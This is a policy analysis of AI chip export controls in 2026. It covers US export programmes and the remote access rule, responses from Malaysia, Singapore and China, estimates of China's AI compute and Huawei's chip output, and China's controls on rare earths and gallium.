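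Selection brings government help but not an export contract, as The Free Press Journal points out. The largest chip agreements are between governments. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The department did not name the model. The full 300,000 would amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H200s, or about 680,000 if they were all Nvidia's newer B200s.

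It is hard to tell how many sales the programme will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Microsoft and IBM were selling worldwide long before the programme existed. The selection criteria partly address this concern by favouring applications where American support could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology. But officials have to judge that largely from what the applicant tells them.

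The programme could also put off some of the countries it is meant to attract, because a government that hears American officials talk about dependence has a reason to keep a second supplier. Chatham House, a London think tank, titled its commentary *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

### Selling to third countries and selling to China

Huang argues that the United States should sell chips to third countries so that they do not buy Chinese ones, and to China so that it does not build its own. These claims rest on different facts, so one can consistently accept the claim about third countries and reject the one about China.

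A Kenyan telecoms company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, for example, would depend on a foreign supplier either way, because Kenya has no AI chip industry that could replace them. If it chooses Nvidia, Huawei loses a customer and the chips add to Kenya's compute. China gains nothing unless the company passes the chips on or rents them to Chinese users. Someone who wants to deny chips to China can therefore support the sale, provided the United States can check where the chips go and who uses them.

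A sale to a Chinese company adds directly to China's compute. Supporters accept this because they expect Huawei to lose orders, but that will happen only if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. In that case, each order that Nvidia wins leaves Huawei with less money and fewer users. If Huawei already sells every chip that its factories can make, Nvidia's sales don't reduce Huawei's. They might even help Huawei compete for customers in countries such as Kenya, because Chinese companies with Nvidia chips need fewer of Huawei's, which leaves more for export.

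American policy also treats allies and adversaries separately. The AI Action Plan offers full packages to allies and expands controls on adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. The exports programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The Commerce Department announced its remote access rule against Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on the same day that it selected the 33 consortia.

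The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt if they report on their shipments. The rule makes it harder to sell to local companies in these five large or growing markets, and favours data centres that American companies run. Even a government that wants to sell widely has to decide how much risk of diversion it will accept. The administration has not ruled out sales to China either, and has reviewed exports of the H200 there case by case since January 2026.

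### China's own plans

The most serious objection to selling to China is that China pursues self-reliance whatever the United States sells it. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. When Washington became willing to sell the H200, Beijing at first blocked imports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been very few deliveries, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* on HeadTopics, a German-language news aggregator. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was turning the chips down because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

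Supporters of sales reply that the Chinese government and Chinese companies want different things. Beijing has been trying to replace Windows and Intel processors for more than two decades, but many Chinese offices still use both because they work well and people know them. AI developers likewise kept using American chips for as long as they could. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in roughly four years. On this view, American controls gave Alibaba and ByteDance a commercial reason to help Huawei, which government plans had never done. Sales would be worthwhile even if they only delayed China's chip programme, because the delay would keep more developers on CUDA.

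The reply is plausible as an account of the years before 2022 but less convincing as a policy for 2026, because Chinese companies now know that Washington can cut them off, and a new licence does not remove that risk. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made matters worse in July 2025 by saying the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

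Beijing can also decide how dependent Chinese companies become on American chips. It can let them buy those chips while Huawei's are scarce, and stop them once Huawei can make enough. In that case, Nvidia would lose the Chinese market after helping China through its shortage.

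## What host countries and China want

The arguments for denying chips and for selling them widely are both about what serves the United States. The governments of host countries, where data centres run on chips that another government controls, want investment, computing power for local companies and researchers, and some say in who uses the machines. China wants the controls lifted but is planning on the assumption that they will stay.

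### What four hosts want

The United Arab Emirates can offer capital and energy. It has gas, sunshine and four nuclear reactors, and its state funds can pay for data centres at home and abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. The UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, which its cabinet adopted in 2019, aims to make the country a world leader in AI. The first of its eight objectives is to "build a reputation as an AI destination", and others cover training, research and the use of AI in government. The country has already had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

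Malaysia has land, electricity and a border with Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they took too much of its limited power and land, and it has approved them sparingly since 2022. Developers went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* reports. That is more than all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024, so developers have probably reserved a good deal of power they will never need. In November 2026, the trade ministry said that Malaysia welcomes the investment but "will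 not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to Global News.

Companies use Singapore to sign contracts, send invoices and settle disputes. Its ministries for digital development and for trade said in November 2026 that they would safeguard "continued access to advanced semiconductors and computing capabilities for legitimate companies", according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Chen notes in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, or US$10.2 billion, in the quarter to July 2025. But that figure counts revenue by where Nvidia sent its bills, and most of the chips went elsewhere. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said at the time that American customers accounted for over 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore.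 This business depends on trust in the paperwork, so accusations of false declarations worry Singapore's government greatly.

India has a huge market and many software engineers. When its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it summed up the aim as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The plan included at least 10,000 AI chips for start-ups and researchers. India also wants foreign data centres, but it wants local companies to get some of the business. Its 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres, provided they sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

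Some of these assets are more useful than others in a negotiation with Washington or an American company. A developer that finds Johor too troublesome can look for land and power in Thailand or Indonesia. Indian customers are harder to replace, and few investors can match Abu Dhabi's state funds. Malaysia and Singapore were therefore less able to refuse when the American rules changed.

### Sovereign compute in Europe and Britain

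European and British officials talk more about the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. "Sovereign compute" usually means computing power that a government can rely on even if a foreign company or state withdraws its services. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended a twentyfold increase in public research compute by 2030, and the government accepted the recommendation. The European Commission announced plans the same year for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

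Writing from a British point of view, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the United States and China can withdraw it within days, even from allies. They point to June 2026, when an American licensing directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for users everywhere.

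Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that all but a handful of states should give up on matching the leaders in training AI models. The cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments secure the means to run models on machines they control, share capacity with their neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access. They also suggest keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a hedge. Nobody can recall such a model once a hospital or ministry has a copy, but relying on open-weight models creates political problems because Chinese companies now lead in them.

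A country that owns its AI supercomputers still depends on American chips. Isambard-AI, the British government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each as fast as an H100, and Britain would need American chips to replace them. Owning such a supercomputer therefore protects a country much better against a sudden loss of service than against a long embargo.

### How Singapore and Malaysia answered the November 2026 rule

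After BIS announced its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, none of the four South-East Asian countries it singles out openly defied it. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a hub for shipping such goods on to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler of BIS the day after the announcement, and the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that Singapore wanted "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. The offer is striking because Singapore guards its legal independence. By 1 December, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was saying that Washington wanted Singapore to shape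 the standard for trusted AI data centres.

Singapore also had complaints. Since February 2025, its police had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Teo said that the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little help and that Singapore had told the US authorities so, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. If she is right, Singapore was trying to enforce its own law but lacked evidence that was in the United States.

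Malaysia had begun to act before the rule came out. On 12 November Johari announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports his explanation that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them. Malaysia has required permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips since 2025, but a permit system screens only exporters who apply. Johari also said that operators would have to pay for power they reserve but do not use.

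Comparing chip imports with electricity use could expose some missing chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 H100s need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. If a company had imported that many and its data centre never drew more than two megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to visit. High power use is weaker evidence that the chips are there, because a site that draws 13 megawatts may be running ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware argued that nobody can work out the number of AI chips from power consumption alone. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers, which would let inspectors match each chip to its import record.

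The law will also cover less than it first seemed to, because Johari later said that operators would have to declare only the chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. His ministry still had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. Many operators only rent out space and power, and may not know who uses the servers. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, while data centres with large Chinese customers need their American licences by about mid-February. Washington may therefore learn who uses Malaysia's data centres before the Malaysian government does. Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won't Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments* reports that Johari has asked the United States for a list of the local companies importing the chips. He wants American officials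 to ask his government when they need something confirmed, whereas Wong would let them check for themselves.

In the meantime Malaysia has complied. Johari told operators on 18 November to follow the American rule. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List on 24 November, Malaysian officials promised to tell operators not to host or serve them. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The article also cites an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, with data centres disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction postponed. The government expects growth of about 5 per cent in 2026. Malaysia exported goods worth RM233 billion, or more than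 US$50 billion, to the United States in 2025, and Johari named that trade as a reason to cooperate.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept limits on Chinese or other foreign companies that want to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection was about chip manufacturing and did not cover the new rules on data centres.

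### China's position

China's government rejects the controls as a whole. On 17 November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). He accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries.

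China objects to what it calls "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of one country's law to what people do in another. American law restricts which Chinese customers a Malaysian company can serve in Malaysia, even if the company bought its chips legally from a factory in Taiwan. The United States justifies such restrictions, including its foreign direct product rule, on the grounds that the chips depend on American technology. American allies have also rejected that reasoning. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Communities replied that goods and technology have no nationality. China's objection is less convincing as a principle because China has claimed similar powers itself. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths,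 though it suspended them a month later.

In practice, Beijing seeks self-reliance. The Communist Party Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several core technologies, with integrated circuits listed first. Shortly after an American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE halted most of its business in 2018, Xi Jinping explained why, saying that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. On this view an American licence offers no security, so China can protest against a ban on the H200 while discouraging its own companies from buying it, without contradicting itself.

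China also says that third countries should be free to trade with it. Guo complained that the rule interferes with China's normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries. Chinese companies have an interest in this because they rent computing power across South-East Asia, but the argument also appeals to hosts that want both Chinese and American customers. The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. Premier Li Qiang similarly warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it. So far, hosts that need American chips have sympathised with parts of this argument but still followed the American rules.

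### The questions of fact

People who want to deny chips, sell them, host them or do without foreign ones disagree partly about whose interests should count. They also make different assumptions about six questions of fact:

1. **Can China replace American chips?** The sooner Huawei and SMIC can make enough good ones, the less time denial gains.
2. **Does selling create dependence?** Huang and Beijing both think that it can, while supporters of denial expect China to leave as soon as it is able to.
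3. **Who gains from a data centre's location?** Hosts expect influence as well as investment, but the supplier's government may keep most of the influence.
4. **Is renting as good as owning?** If Chinese companies can train leading models on rented machines in Johor, a ban on shipments to China misses much of the problem. A landlord can also cut them off, which a seller cannot do.
5. **How many chips do smugglers move?** A few thousand a year would hardly change China's total. Several hundred thousand would undermine denial and make every host a suspect.
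6. **Can enforcement keep up?** BIS has few officers abroad, and buyers can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one.

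## How far China can replace the chips, and what it can withhold

Whether China can do without American chips depends on how much computing power it already has and how quickly its own factories can add to it. No government publishes a reliable count, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, customs records and press reports.

### China's share of AI compute

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million. China's share is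 therefore roughly two million H100-equivalents.

In April 2026 a newsletter on Chinese technology tried to count the chips route by route. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
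| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A colleague independently estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run the models they offer, and got nearly the same total. The agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

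ChinaTalk's total is higher than Epoch's mainly because it includes rented chips. These raise its estimate of China's share of the chips sold worldwide from 9 per cent, or about 1.8 million chips, to 14 per cent. Other measures give similar shares. Epoch AI found that China had 15 per cent of the performance of the large chip clusters it could identify in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to estimate China's share in gigawatts, and gets about 11 per cent. Measuring by electricity slightly overstates China's share of computing power, because Chinese-made chips use more electricity for each calculation.

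According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit ones.

China has to add compute quickly to keep even this share, because the compute in the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

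### How many chips China makes

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, comes next with about 470,000 chips, but they are weak and equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips, equivalent to 26,000 to 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has, on paper, overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, partly because Nvidia's official sales there stopped for a time.

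Estimates of Huawei's yearly output differ by a factor of four. McGuire's December 2025 article, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, contains the main forecasts from that year, and a detailed model by Epoch AI provides the later figures. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend, and its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.77 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
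| US Commerce Department, all of China | 2025 | 200,000 | up to 150,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | up to 230,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | up to 310,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | about 500,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | about 640,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | about 1.3 million |

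Epoch's figure for 2025 is twice the highest forecast McGuire could find, although he had himself used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. People who relied on the Commerce Department's number therefore seem to have badly underestimated Huawei, though they were right that it is far behind. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent.

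Epoch reached its 2026 estimate by working out how many chips each of Huawei's possible sources of memory would support. It estimates 750,000 chips with ordinary memory, 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Fewer than a sixth of the chips would therefore use HBM from Chinese factories. Epoch inferred the figure for newly smuggled HBM from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls it "highly speculative". The total, however, matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

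### Lithography, yields and memory

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors in China, has only the older deep ultraviolet machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To draw finer details than one exposure allows, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Every extra exposure takes time on an expensive machine and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. Epoch reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

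The Dutch government keeps extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. It has also required licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines since September 2023, and it added two older models a year later. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023. These rules make it harder for SMIC to expand, but it keeps the machines it bought earlier. Huawei is paying for Chinese replacements. The Taiwanese journalist 田 reports in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* that a start-up Huawei supports has built a prototype of an advanced deep ultraviolet machine, which analysts think is several years from matching ASML in mass production.

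Difficult manufacturing means more defects, and large chips suffer most from them. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those work, D is about 0.0026. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910C, would then work only 18 per cent of the time, and one of 400 square millimetres 35 per cent of the time. The real defect rate is a trade secret, but the example shows why Huawei shrank the dies in its next chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres. The price is performance. The 950 counts as half an H100, which makes it weaker than the chip it replaces.

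Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. BIS began requiring a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, when Chinese companies were buying as much as they could. Epoch estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year, mostly an older type from Samsung, and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce HBM. It had enough equipment for 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects its monthly capacity to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

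Huawei has responded to its shortage of HBM by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. A language model first reads the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each piece. The 950PR, meant for reading, uses cheaper memory with less than half the bandwidth, and Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which suits writing. The split makes good use of scarce HBM, but it leaves half of Huawei's 2026 output less useful for writing answers, which is much of what a model does.

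By Epoch's estimate, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. More memory won't help as much by then. Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but its chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. The overall gap therefore narrows only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. (These ratios leave out the foreign memory that Huawei is using up in 2026.)

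In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch presents this as a failure to catch up, since Nvidia should make several times as many in 2028. But Huawei's output that year would nearly equal the whole world's compute at the end of 2025. If what matters is what Chinese developers can do, rather than whether they can match American ones, the controls delay them by only a few years.

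Huawei also hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's machines by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Export controls don't cover most of the equipment for joining the dies. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use it in its AI chips in 2030. Nvidia expects to have stacked processors two years earlier, made on a much denser process.

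### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

Many of the processors in Huawei's nominally Chinese chips came from Taiwan. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. But in October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, and found a die made by TSMC.

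TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the American government. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Epoch describes Sophgo as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers, though Sophgo also sold products of its own. The public evidence is the match between the two dies, which shows that the silicon reached Huawei but doesn't show who arranged it.

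McGuire estimates that Huawei got nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. An Ascend 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so that is enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, or about 920,000 H100-equivalents if a fifth fail during packaging, as Epoch assumes. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese chip companies together had produced almost exactly that much by early 2026. Huawei had probably not used every die by then, and SMIC certainly made some of the processors. But a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, and McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

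The old rules made this hard for the foundry to catch. Sophgo was not on the Entity List. The 910B has a TPP of about 5,300, enough to require a licence for export to China since October 2023, but TPP describes a finished chip. A foundry makes bare dies from a customer's layout, and it had largely relied on the customer to say what they were for.

BIS reversed that starting point with the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, issued on the same day it added Sophgo to the Entity List. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometres or finer is a controlled AI chip, so an unknown designer can no longer get one just by describing it as another kind of chip. Unless BIS has approved the designer, a trusted packaging company must confirm that the finished chip contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.

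The packaging company can estimate the number of transistors in a die by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 665-square-millimetre die has around 60 billion, twice the limit of 30 billion. A front company could still order dies less than half that size and lie about who wanted them, but it would get much less computing power from each one. The rule did not affect the dies that Huawei already had.

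Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of more than $1 billion. The threat of such a penalty outweighs the small profit on one order, which gives a foundry good reason to question its customers.

### Larger clusters and more electricity

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack so that all can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. The Huawei system is more powerful overall, equivalent to about 295 Nvidia H100s, compared with 163 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s.

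Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Epoch cautions that this number isn't comparable with Nvidia's 72, because Huawei can't build a network in which thousands of chips all exchange data at full speed. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and data travelling between groups must share links that may be congested. This arrangement suits some work, such as running the many recent models that consist of specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which handle each word. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between them are short. For other work, performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

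Customers are still buying Huawei's chips. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, though it didn't say how large the systems were. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also moved the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. An earlier launch won't produce more chips if there is no memory for them, and Xu Zhijun, a Huawei chairman, has admitted to severe shortages of processors, memory and optical parts.

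Huawei's systems use substantially more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computation. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws almost four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and more than twice as much for the same arithmetic. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts each. An actual H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. Epoch projects that the next building there, with Ascend 950DTs, will need even more, about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, although TPP understates what those chips can do because they have fast memory and can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

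China has enough electricity to run Huawei's chips. At Horinger's rate of power use, all the chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, and China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone. Even McGuire, who is not optimistic about Chinese chips, counts electricity among the things in which China equals or surpasses the United States. The constraint is how many chips Huawei can make. Even after its latest expansion in August 2026, Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

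### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

While China works on replacing American chips, it can withhold materials that American industry needs. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Several of the 17 rare earth metals are used in strong permanent magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and did 91 per cent of the refining, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

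China's leverage comes from refining rare earths, since a mine in California or Australia is of limited use without a plant to process the ore. An AI chip is mostly silicon, so a Chinese embargo would not quickly stop TSMC. It would put pressure on car makers, arms manufacturers and, more slowly, the companies that build chip-making machines.

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023. In December 2024, one day after BIS published its HBM controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. Many people took the ban as retaliation, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* notes.

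In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. These licences caused more trouble. Chinese exporters had to tell the Commerce Ministry who would use the material and for what, and then wait for weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The applications also gave Chinese officials a detailed view of foreign supply chains, much as American licence applications do for BIS.

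On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to more metals and the technology for processing them, and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It also announced case-by-case review for rare earths used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, which covers every factory that makes AI chips. These measures were the closest China has come to copying the foreign direct product rule, and they threatened Taiwan, South Korea and Europe as well as the United States. News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* suggests that Beijing may have miscalculated by confronting all of them at once.

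Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year and later suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, according to TRT World's *China ends tech metal ban following Xi-Trump summit in Korea*. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* reports that the White House said China would also issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, and that this amounted to removing the April controls. The White House's description overstates the change, because general licences make the controls less burdensome but the ministry can still revoke them.

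| Chinese measure | Introduced | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force, eased by general licences |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

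The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China prolonged the rare-earth pause by only two months on 9 November 2026. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the metals ban, also by two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing requirements and the prohibition on supplying American military users remained in effect. American officials complained that China was not fully carrying out its Busan promises. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the truce runs out.

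### Nexperia

China also has a chokepoint in cheap chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents and go into almost every car. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned Nexperia since 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and its affiliate rule of 29 September 2025 extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared the loss of technology and production to China. A Dutch court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Wingtech denied wrongdoing and accused the Dutch of political bias. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the affiliate rule. The Dutch minister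 denied acting under American pressure.

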